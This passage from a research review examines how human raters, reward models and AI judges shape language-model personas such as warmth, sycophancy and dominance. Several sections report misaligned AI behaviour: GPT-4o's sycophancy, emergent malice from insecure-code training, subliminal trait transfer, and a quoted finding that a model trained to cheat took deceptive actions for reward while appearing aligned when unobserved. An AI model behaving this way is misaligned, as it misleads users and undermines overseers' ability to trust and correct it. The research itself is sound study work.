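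They scored each student out of 8. Up to four points depended on how highly the student's agreement with its own group of statements ranked among its agreement with all the groups, and up to four on how highly its agreement with that group ranked among all the students. A student whose answers were unrelated to its constitution would score 5 on average.

| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
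|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Students picked up a general outlook from text about a single kind of harm. The consequentialist students, for instance, became more utilitarian and less attached to fixed rules on questions their training had not covered. Because 500 replies about harassment don't state a full theory of ethics, this result fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains.

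The starting model already tended to agree with the virtue ethics statements, so the constitution can explain only part of the final model's perfect score. An experimenter who tested only the final model would have attributed the whole score to the constitution.

The Subordinate result is the most relevant to dominance because that constitution prescribes obedience. The Subordinate scores are no better than chance. But the broad Subordinate student hedged so much that it seldom agreed with anything, and openly disagreed with only 5% of the statements about deferring to authority. Whether it counts as submissive depends on how one scores evasive answers. A questionnaire about beliefs is a poor test of submissiveness, and the student's replies to users who give it orders would be more informative.

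### Traits that move together

A supervisor that writes text for one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training* took the 11 Qwen models that Maiya and colleagues had released and scored each of them against all 11 constitutions. The scoring method, EigenBench, has the models in a pool judge one another's answers to moral dilemmas. It combines their verdicts into a score $t$ for each model, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves. The study reports the change from the untrained Qwen as

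$$400\log_{10}\frac{t}{t_{\text{untrained}}},$$

so a gain of 100 points means a score about 1.8 times as high.

On average, training on a constitution raised a model's score for that constitution by 156 points. Sycophancy rose most, by 241 points, and goodness least, by 15. Goodness may have risen so little because the starting model's makers had already trained it to be helpful and harmless. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score. Evidently, a model can become kinder to the user without behaving better in general, at least as these constitutions define kindness and good conduct.

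Oddly, the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points for misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. When the researchers instead prompted the untrained Qwen to be sarcastic, the link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared, apparently because the judges took the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance. The 25-point gap is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may be unreliable because it gives more weight to misaligned judges when measuring misalignment. Still, developers who want a cooler, wittier assistant should also check for unintended changes such as misalignment.

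The study also used prompts to give three of the trained models three different personas. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variance in the scores and the prompts for 21.5%. Training accounted for 95% of the variance in lovingness, but the prompts accounted for 57% of the variance in misalignment. Prompts had overwhelmed training in the Feeling and Thinking experiment described earlier, so neither method is stronger in general. Maiya and colleagues probably trained their models more thoroughly, and they measured the content of free answers rather than choices on a questionnaire.

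Single traits are also hard to isolate. The researchers who swapped GLM for DeepSeek trained ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. Each adapter changed its target trait the most but also shifted the others. A control adapter, whose constitution specified no change in any of the five traits, made the model apologise more than the untrained model when users wrongly disputed its answers. The increase was almost as large as the one from training for high agreeableness. Some of the deference that follows character training may therefore come from the training procedure rather than the written persona.

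These researchers also changed the DPO pairs so that the teacher wrote both the preferred and the rejected reply. The two replies then differed mainly in the trait, and the adapters affected unrelated traits less. This supports the earlier point that the student learns the teacher's other habits from pairs that combine a teacher's reply with a student's reply.

The user's side of the training conversations matters too. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that ordinary warmth training often made models easier to misuse. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and paired them with warm, calming replies. On all four models they tested, the students stayed warm and became safer than the originals. The low agreeableness in the title belongs to the simulated users, so the result does not support making assistants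 disagreeable. The adapter that lowered Llama's own agreeableness made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

This suggests that some of the harm in the warmth study came from the training examples rather than from warmth itself. If the examples show a friendly assistant only in easy conversations, the student model can't learn from them how a friendly assistant says no.

### Supervised tuning, DPO and text without a teacher

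An older comparison seemed to show that training on written answers shapes a model's personality while preference training hardly changes it. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations. They used it to measure how Llama 2's traits changed as it was trained into Tulu 2, first through supervised fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions and answers and then through DPO. The table gives the changes in points and the changes in warmth and dominance they imply. The ranges come from the two rotation angles discussed earlier, 23.5° and 45°, and assume that a point represents the same amount of change on both traits.

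| Stage | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Implied warmth | Implied dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +22.9 | −22.9 | 0 to +12 | −30 to −32 |
| DPO | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.2 to +1.6 | +0.7 to +1.2 |

On the converted scores, supervised fine-tuning mainly made Llama 2 more submissive. The rise of 22.9 in agreeableness would by itself make the model much warmer, but extraversion also fell, which cancelled some or all of that warmth and lowered dominance.

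Later work also found that training on written answers can change a persona a great deal, and in the warmth study a few thousand replies were enough. DPO's effect is not always small. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, much of Qwen's gain in lovingness appeared during the DPO stage, before any supervised training on self-descriptions. The preferred replies came from a teacher playing a loving character, whereas Tulu 2's developers wanted better answers in general. Tulu 2's DPO also came after supervised tuning had already moved the persona. The traits expressed in the text or preferences therefore seem to matter more than the training method. It is harder to tell whether a supervisor can pass a persona to a student through scores alone, without writing any text.

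Traits can also shift without a supervisor. *Experiences Build Characters* further pretrained 11 copies of the base model Llama-3-8B, each on about 69 million tokens from a different mixture of ordinary text, such as court opinions, classic novels or programming forums. The researchers grouped the texts to suit roles such as a legal analyst or a literary classicist, but no supervisor wrote replies for the copies to imitate or scored their output. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, extraversion fell in all 11 copies, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16. Agreeableness began at 3.07 and ended between 2.86 and 3.14, with the lowest score in the copy trained on court opinions. The copy trained on mathematics and scientific papers scored highest, which the study attributes partly to mathematicians' habit of writing "we".

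These shifts are small compared with the spread of the answers. If the questionnaire's thousand items divide evenly among the five traits, the sampling error for each score is about 0.09. All 11 drops in extraversion are also measured against the same base-model score, so if that score came out high by chance, every copy would appear to have dropped. Even so, some of Tulu 2's lost extraversion could have come from training on more text of almost any kind, rather than from the manner of the answers it learned to imitate.

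## Supervisors that only score: human raters, reward models and AI judges

After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

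The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply leads by 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, it trails by 0.2. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.01, a lead of 0.4 adds 40 to the log-odds of a frank reply at the optimum, and a deficit of 0.2 subtracts 20. A modest change in the weights a developer gives its supervisors could therefore switch a model from frank to flattering replies, if training runs for long enough.

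The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Such feedback also helped the model pass OpenAI's checks. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and early users seemed to like the model. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had used to train the model.

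### What raters reward

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured which traits human ratings encourage. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot replies. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings. Another also learned a code for each person, the length of ten tokens, to adapt to that person's taste. Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the same people talked to these models and to the original Llama without knowing which was which.

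On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the personalised version 5.8 points above it. An AI judge then scored the conversations for four traits, each from 1 to 10. The table shows how the two fine-tuned versions differed on these traits from the models without this fine-tuning. It also shows the change in rating that was associated with one more point of each trait, holding the other traits and reply length constant.

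| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of trait |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no reliable effect |

Relationship-seeking means behaving like a friend instead of a tool, which is close to warmth. Opinionatedness is one part of dominance, and sycophancy combines friendliness with deference. These ratings therefore seem to have made Llama warmer and, if anything, slightly less dominant. People valued specific answers more than either friendly trait, so the ratings don't show that they mainly wanted flattery.

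Twenty-one chatbots wrote the replies that people rated, and DPO raises the probability of the preferred ones. Llama could therefore have picked up some of those chatbots' habits as well as the raters' preferences. A control model trained on the same replies with shuffled ratings would help to separate the two influences.

Personalisation added only 1.5 points, but this may understate how much it matters whose ratings a developer uses. The dataset has about 46 ratings per person, which is not much for learning an individual's taste. The personalised version also used the same weights for every user and varied only the short code. A model trained entirely on one person's ratings might differ much more.

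Kirk and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge can stand in for a particular person. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversations and asked it to rank the four models in the experiment. Across the whole group, the models' strengths estimated from GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those estimated from human rankings. For individuals, GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. An AI judge could therefore reproduce a group's average preferences while losing most of the differences between individual raters.

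### Changing the raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared groups of raters directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored model's replies to prompts about gender. They then trained copies of seven starting models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, or White or Black participants. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained copies for toxicity and for emotional awareness, meaning how well a reply recognises and considers the user's feelings.

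Averaged over the seven models, training on liberals' ratings produced about 5 percentage points more emotional awareness than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on White participants' ratings produced about 5 points more than training on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced about 3.5 points less toxicity than training on men's. For comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, and training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 8. The differences between rater groups were therefore small relative to the full effect for toxicity but large for emotional awareness, although the groups' training sets were smaller than the full one.

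Oddly, the conservative and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness. This need not mean that they preferred colder replies. DPO learns from which replies a group rates above others, not from how high its ratings are overall. The evaluation could also favour one group's taste. If GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal and White raters, copies trained on their ratings would score higher even if every group had taught its own idea equally well. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies, which is not enough to rule out a bias of 5 points.

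How the researchers handled disagreement among raters affected toxicity more than the raters' sex did. Keeping every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24 points, taking a majority vote lowered it by 16, and using only unanimous ratings lowered it by 4. Some of this difference comes from the amount of data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies and requiring unanimity discards most of them. Still, two companies that hired the same raters could end up with noticeably different models if they combined the ratings differently.

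The training method made a large difference too. When Ali and colleagues trained for both traits at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 16 points and GRPO by only 2, possibly because DPO's pairs included toxic replies from the uncensored model, while GRPO can penalize only the toxicity that the student itself writes.

The rater effects were consistent across the seven starting models, so this is some of the best evidence that changing the supervisor moves different models in the same direction. It does not show how much of the initial persona remains, because an average over models does not measure how far apart the models were after fine-tuning.

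### Scoring the persona or the quality

An AI judge can score a reply's manner or its usefulness, and these may train different personas. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of feedback in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. By "persona" they meant the approach taken in a single piece of advice, which can change from one user to the next, rather than a model's default personality. They classified advice first by whether it comforts or challenges, and then by whether it helps the person see the situation realistically and make their own choice. Healer is constructive comfort, and Stoic is constructive challenge. Enabler is comfort that goes along with unsupported claims or bypasses the person's own choice, and Doomer is harsh criticism that offers no way forward. Technician is neutral practical help.

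Healer replies made up 46% of the highly rated human replies to 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit, and between 91% and 99.8% of the replies from each of three leading chatbots. In the open model Olmo-3-7B, their share rose from 27% before any fine-tuning to 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% in the finished model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Most of this model's shift towards comfort came while it was learning to imitate written answers, before its developers used any preference data.

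Kumar and colleagues compared 13 ways of training Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to vary its approach. Persona feedback rewarded replies that closely matched the human reply in how comforting they were and how well they supported the person's own judgement. Quality feedback rated tone, understanding, truthfulness, harm and padding, without comparing the reply to the human one. Three of the methods trained the model to imitate the human replies. This restored variety and made the model challenge people more, but much of that challenge was contemptuous, and raters preferred the original model's advice.

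In the most successful recipe, the model wrote replies with guidance from human examples, learned to imitate the ones that persona feedback selected, and then went through GRPO with quality feedback. A similar recipe used DPO instead of imitation. The table shows how often the replies matched the constructive form of the human approach, and how often they pushed back when the situation called for it.

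| Training | Matched human approach | Pushed back when warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Persona feedback by imitation | 32.6% | 39.5% |
| The same, then quality feedback | 40.7% | 51.0% |
| Persona feedback by DPO | 29.8% | 21.4% |
| The same, then quality feedback | 34.8% | 33.0% |

This is also a small test of the report's main question, because the same quality supervisor trained two models that started with different personas. Before quality training, the model trained by imitation pushed back 18.1 percentage points more often than the one trained by DPO. Afterwards, both models pushed back more often, but the gap was still 18.0 points. Measured in log-odds, about 86% of it remained. This fits the additive formula for reward with a KL penalty, though two starting models are too few to establish a rule, and this supervisor did not target a particular level of pushback.

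The initial persona also limited what a judge could reward. In six attempts, the original Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gave at least one constructively challenging reply in only 7.9% of the situations that called for one, compared with 97.2% for comfort. In situations that called for challenge, about nine in ten groups of eight replies would therefore contain none. Even so, GRPO with persona feedback alone matched the human approach 32.2% of the time, about as often as imitation did. Its score measured distance from the human reply, so a reply that was only slightly less soothing could still score higher than the others. The match rate also counts comfort and practical help, so it could rise without much improvement in challenge.

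Persona scores were less dependable than quality scores. Kumar and colleagues had one AI judge, Gemma, choose the best of 64 replies and another, Qwen, score the choice. Qwen's scores improved 56% as much as Gemma's for quality, but only 28% as much for persona. Training a model hard against a single judge's persona scores could therefore produce large apparent gains that do not show up in another judge's scores.

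In a test with 159 people, the model trained with the best recipe beat the original model 56% of the time on expected long-term help, but only 49.5% of the time on what the person seeking advice would want immediately. A developer who collected only immediate preferences would have seen no benefit. The same people also rated the new model's advice 0.21 points more harmful on a 7-point scale, although both AI judges had rated it less harmful.

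### Feedback in words

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained separate adapters on a small Qwen model to be warm, impersonal, concise or thorough. An AI critic read each reply and wrote down what to change and what to keep. A frozen copy of the original model then received the critic's comments and a description of the persona, and the adapter learned to match the frozen copy's probabilities for each next token. The critic wrote no replies for the adapter to copy, but this method is closer to on-policy distillation than to training on a score alone.

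The warm and impersonal adapters won the critic's approval early in training. The concise adapter improved more slowly, and the thorough one finished with the lowest approval of the four. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model can often change its voice through local word choices, whereas the right amount of detail depends on the whole answer. If so, feedback should change warmth faster than it changes traits that depend on planning a reply. Dominance could involve both wording and planning, since it includes giving orders, which is partly a matter of wording, as well as taking charge of a problem.

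The finding is weakly supported, however, because it rests on approval from the critic that supervised the training, not on a separate test. An adapter may also win approval early because the original model already wrote in roughly that voice, or because the critic is stricter about detail than about tone. Another of Shen and colleagues' experiments shows that the critic can miss differences that a separate judge detects. In their main method, replies that the critic accepted did not change the weights. Adapters that learned from every reply won similar approval from the critic, but the separate judge preferred the main method's answers 61% of the time.

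### The reward model's own starting model

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to give scores, so the supervisor has a starting model of its own. Christian and colleagues, whose controlled experiments were described earlier, also examined 10 leading reward models released by other developers, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They asked each one to score single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half asked, in various wordings, for the greatest thing ever, and half asked for the worst thing.

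For the greatest thing, the Llama models again leaned towards agency words and the Gemma models towards communion words, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranking from the favoured group would beat one from the other group about 61% of the time at a difference of 0.40, so the groups overlap a great deal.

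Llama's preference for agency is also only relative to Gemma's preferences. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Llama reward model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and none for a Gemma reward model. Someone who looked only at a Llama model might well conclude that it favoured communion.

These 10 models differ in size and in the methods their developers used, as well as in origin. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. The same difference appeared in the controlled runs, which removed almost all of these problems by training a small Llama and a small Gemma on the same comparisons. The two language models already differed in this way before reward training, in both their instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

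Reward training moved the Gemma and Llama reward models towards each other. With about 77,000 comparisons, the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". Shrinking the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even more may not always be enough. A pair of reward models from other developers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities. In the Qwen reward model, the preference for communion over agency seemed to grow during training.

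These findings concern how reward models rank single words. Christian and colleagues did not test how assistants trained with these reward models treat people. A reward model that scores "love" above "freedom" as the greatest thing ever might still score a sympathetic reply about a late assignment no higher than an unsympathetic one.

A small inherited leaning could still matter, because training magnifies it. Suppose a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model learn from the same human ratings, but the Gemma model scores warm replies 0.1 points further above cold ones than the Llama model does. With β at 0.05, that difference adds 2 to the final log-odds of a warm reply, which makes the odds about seven times as high. A company that switched from the Llama reward model to the Gemma one would therefore change its assistant's personality, even if it kept the same raters and the same starting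 model for the assistant.

If a company builds both the assistant and the reward model on Llama, Llama's leanings enter the formula twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. The control described earlier, pairing students with supervisors from other model families, would separate these two influences, provided all the reward models were trained on the same human comparisons.

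### Traits that pass through scores alone

A supervisor might even pass on a trait while scoring text unrelated to it. In the original experiments on subliminal learning, researchers fine-tuned a student on number sequences or code written by a teacher with a certain trait. The student acquired the trait even after they filtered the text for signs of it. That student was imitating the teacher's own output, so the teacher's choice of numbers or symbols could carry the trait.

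Kim and Choi removed the teacher's text. Their students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Training also changed the students in many other ways, such as teaching them the format of the lists and making them write the most typical lists more often. Those changes were larger than the effect of the judge's animal, so comparing a student before and after training would not have revealed much about that effect.

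Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair began with the same weights and saw the same prompts, but one had a judge that favoured elephants, say, and the other had a judge that favoured tigers. Let $B$ be how much more log-probability a student gives to "elephant" than to "tiger" on 40 questions about its favourite animal. The transferred preference is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right),$$

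where $\Delta B$ is the change during training. If $B$ rises by 0.10 under the elephant judge and by 0.03 under the tiger judge, $S$ is 0.035. The 0.03 that both students gained cancels out, because it reveals nothing about which judge they had.

The experiment had 48 combinations, or cells, of two students, two types of list, six pairs of animals and two ways of giving the judge its preference (instruction or fine-tuning). Kim and Choi dropped two cells because the student wrote too few valid lists, which left the 46 mentioned earlier. Transfer succeeded in 17 of these, at a false discovery rate of 5%. A transfer of 0.035, about the middle of the range, means that the relative odds of the two animal names differ by about 7% between the paired students. In 12 cells, the researchers tested whether students would name a different animal. They saw a shift in two, which could be chance given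 the number of tests.

They divide the process into four stages. In emission, the two judges score the same lists differently because of their animals. In absorption, the lists that a judge favours happen to be ones that push the student towards that judge's animal. The pushes then have to accumulate over training, which is the transfer stage, and in the last stage, behaviour, the shift has to reach the student's answers. For the first update, emission and absorption combine as

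$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list $c$. The factor $k(c)$ measures how much making list $c$ more likely also favours the elephant over the tiger. It is a product of two gradients, like the earlier product that described how training on one reply affects another.

The judges' preferences were partly based on superficial features of the lists. Judges of syllable lists favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of number lists favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Much of this pattern remained when a judge was told that it hated the animal. Kim and Choi retrained six cells with different instructions, and transfer appeared in five when the judge was told it loved the animal, three when it was told it hated the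 animal and two when it was only given text about the animal. Part of what reaches the student is therefore an association with a word rather than the judge's attitude.

To check that the difference between the judges caused the transfer, Kim and Choi split the score into the two judges' average and the part that differed between them. Removing the second part eliminated the transfer in both cells they tested, although the students changed just as much in other ways. The difference between the judges made up only a few per cent of the variation in the scores, so someone inspecting a judge's average behaviour would probably miss it.

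Transfer depended on a close match between judge and student. With judges built on the other model family, Kim and Choi did not detect transfer in any of the 46 cells. They also tried two larger judges, one from each family, in eight of the cells where transfer had succeeded, and again did not detect it, even when judge and student came from the same family. These judges still had recognisable preferences, but for different lists, which did not push the student towards the animal. The tests could have missed a small effect, but pooled across the cells, judges built on the student's own model had a clearly larger effect than those from the other family.

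The last set of experiments tested preferences about manner instead of animals. One judge was told that it liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and the paired judge was told that it liked polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students still wrote only syllables or numbers. The table shows how far each student's preference about its own manner moved towards the judge's during training. The figures are effect sizes over 40 pairs of runs, so they reflect how consistent a shift was, not how noticeable it would be to a user. Asterisks mark reliable shifts.

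| Judge's preference | Llama, syllables | Llama, numbers | Qwen, syllables | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude over polite | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.57* |
| Harsh over gentle | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.95* | +0.62* |
| Persuasive over neutral | +0.10 | +0.51* | +0.42* | −0.41* |

Four of the six reliable shifts went towards the judge's preference and two went against it. The Qwen student that wrote syllables for a rude judge also shifted reliably towards rudeness partway through training, but the effect faded. Harshness and rudeness are close to low warmth, so this is the most direct evidence that a judge can affect warmth through scores on unrelated text. However, the students' implied choices between two descriptions of their own manner shifted by at most about one percentage point, and Kim and Choi did not measure whether the students became ruder to people.

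With the same instructions to the judge, a student could move towards the judge's manner, away from it or not at all, depending on the student's weights and on what it was writing. This is also evidence against the view that a student simply drifts towards its supervisor's personality. Measurements of the judge and the untrained student partly predicted what happened. The three cells with the weakest absorption never showed transfer, and the other nine all began to move in the direction that absorption predicted, though some later reversed. A developer could run the same check on a judge before training, using lists or replies that the student has already written.

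## What the starting model still decides

No supervisor specifies a whole personality. A judge that rewards sympathy may give the same score to a sympathetic reply that takes charge of the problem and to one that waits for instructions. The starting model's tendencies then largely determine which kind of reply the fine-tuned model writes.

### Choosing among characters

The persona selection model is an account of where those inclinations come from. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives a model a distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Later training acts as evidence about which version is right. Training the model to give a certain reply to a prompt makes characters who would give that reply more probable and others less probable. The model still has a distribution after this training, so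 the conversation can bring out different versions of the Assistant. On this account, one can predict the model's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

For a character $k$ and training examples of prompts $x_i$ with replies $y_i$, the idea amounts to

$$P(k \mid \text{training}) \propto P_0(k)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, k),$$

where $P_0(k)$ is the character's weight after pretraining. Suppose a brusque expert starts out 100 times as probable as a kind one, but the kind one is twice as likely to write each training reply. Seven replies are enough to reverse the odds, since $2^7$ is 128. Now suppose there are two kind experts, one bossy and one deferential, who are equally likely to write every training reply. Their relative odds never change, however long training runs. If the theory is right, a supervisor can easily overturn an initial persona on the traits it rewards, while the starting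 model settles the traits that the training examples leave open.

The best evidence comes from cases where narrow training changes how a model answers unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. A writer who uses those bird names probably lived at that time. Similarly, models that learned to slip insecure code into their answers became malicious in general. This did not happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, presumably because doing what someone asks is no sign of malice.

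Measurements inside models also suggest that later training reuses what pretraining built. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a probe could read emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of their instruction-tuned versions. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines how much one can learn about a trained assistant's behaviour by questioning its base model, and its title suggests that this approach can work.

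A reader of the original post complained that the theory explains results only after they are known. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well, so if the insecure-code model had stayed benign, the theory would have seemed to explain that too. Marks replied that the training examples looked deliberately bad, and that nobody could have presented the opposite result on bird names as support for the theory. The reader still disagreed about the code but admitted that the bird-name result was harder to dismiss. The complaint has some force for anyone using the theory to choose a base model, because they have to predict the persona before training.

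Marks and colleagues themselves reject the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced the user's message, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

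### Whether reinforcement learning only selects

Strong reinforcement learning might produce behaviour that no character in the pretraining text had. Networks that began with random weights and saw no human games have learned to play Go better than any human, so reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without an initial persona. Marks and colleagues accept this and cite mixed evidence about language models. Small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, while other models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining text.

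They reply that adapting an existing character is usually the easier solution for training to reach. Nearly all later training consists of conversations, and it rewards behaviour that a knowledgeable, helpful person could plausibly show. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to many uses instead of growing new limbs. They also report that the theory did not seem to become less reliable during 2025, when developers greatly increased this later training, though they think it could in future.

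One reader suggested that reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant. Marks took this to mean that the final persona would descend from the Assistant but not resemble any character from pretraining, much as mammals' forelimbs differ from their common ancestor's. Warmth scores could then show no trace of an initial persona even though the final one developed from it.

Training may also split one persona into several. *RL creates split personas*, a forum post, proposes that a model learns to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in each context. Suppose training rewards ruthlessness in coding tasks and consideration in ordinary conversations. Each coding task makes the model more ruthless, both in general and in coding specifically. The conversations reverse the general change but leave much of the change specific to coding. Users would then find the model considerate in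 conversation but ruthless during long programming jobs.

*RL creates split personas* contains no new experiments, but the discussion below the post quotes a suggestive result from a developer's risk report. Researchers trained Claude Opus 4.8 on many ways of cheating at its tasks. According to the quoted passage, the model then took harmful or deceptive actions to get reward but appeared aligned in contexts where nothing suggested reward or grading. A single persona that tries to please whoever is grading would behave in much the same way. The post leaves open whether split personas or a single persona is the better description, and acknowledges that split personas do not explain why models mention graders more often as training goes on.

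The persona selection model allows for some splitting between personas, since it doesn't require the Assistant to be the same in every context. Marks and colleagues describe how a model might learn to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics without any of its characters lying. It could usually play Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics came up. Neither character has the goal of hiding the information, so training would have added the switching. A study of warmth and dominance therefore needs to test the final model on several kinds of task, because a warm supervisor might change how a model chats and leave its initial persona intact everywhere else.

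### Trait directions that form early in pretraining

If later training selects from what pretraining supplies, traits should be present in a model long before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for them in 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026). They extracted persona vectors, the activation directions described earlier, for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a part, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue sentences about what Alex would do.

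Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The directions also kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (an angle of more than 70 degrees).

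Even so, the early vectors could steer the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added them to the activations of OLMo-3 after each later stage of training and measured how much each trait increased. After supervised fine-tuning, the impoliteness vector had less effect, probably because the demonstrations were polite, while the other three vectors had more. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened after the next stage, DPO. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check then changed the effects only slightly. Impoliteness is the closest of the four traits to low warmth, and the timing of its vector's decline fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that most of the same model's shift towards comforting advice came during supervised fine-tuning.

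The results partly carried over to Apertus-8B, a model with different pretraining data. Its later training generally suppressed the vectors less, but evil was an exception. Evil vectors from before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its roughly 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training only adjusts its volume. But the volume is what a user notices, and their measure does not capture it. They report

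$$\Delta = \text{score with the vector} - \text{score without it}.$$

An assistant that scores 5 out of 100 for rudeness by default and 45 with the vector has the same $\Delta$, 40, as one that scores 40 by default and 80 with it, though the second is far ruder to ordinary users. "Suppression" here therefore means that a vector has less effect, which need not mean that the default trait has declined. In the study, the pretrained OLMo-3 had an evil direction even though it showed almost no evil by default. It averaged less than 2 out of 100 for evil without steering, and adding an evil vector raised its score by about 10 to 13 points on average, depending on how the researchers had extracted the vector.

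An early direction may also keep working without being the one that the finished assistant mainly relies on, because several quite different directions seem able to make a model evil. The researchers extracted evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and all three worked even though their cosine similarities with one another were below 0.5.

### What two open models show, hide and resist

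*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) scored 53 traits in two assistants, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with and without steering. A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. It counted as intractable if it started below 70 and hardly moved, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to extract a steering vector.

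| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: natural | Steerable | Intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General personality (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4, plus evil |
| Primary teaching (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

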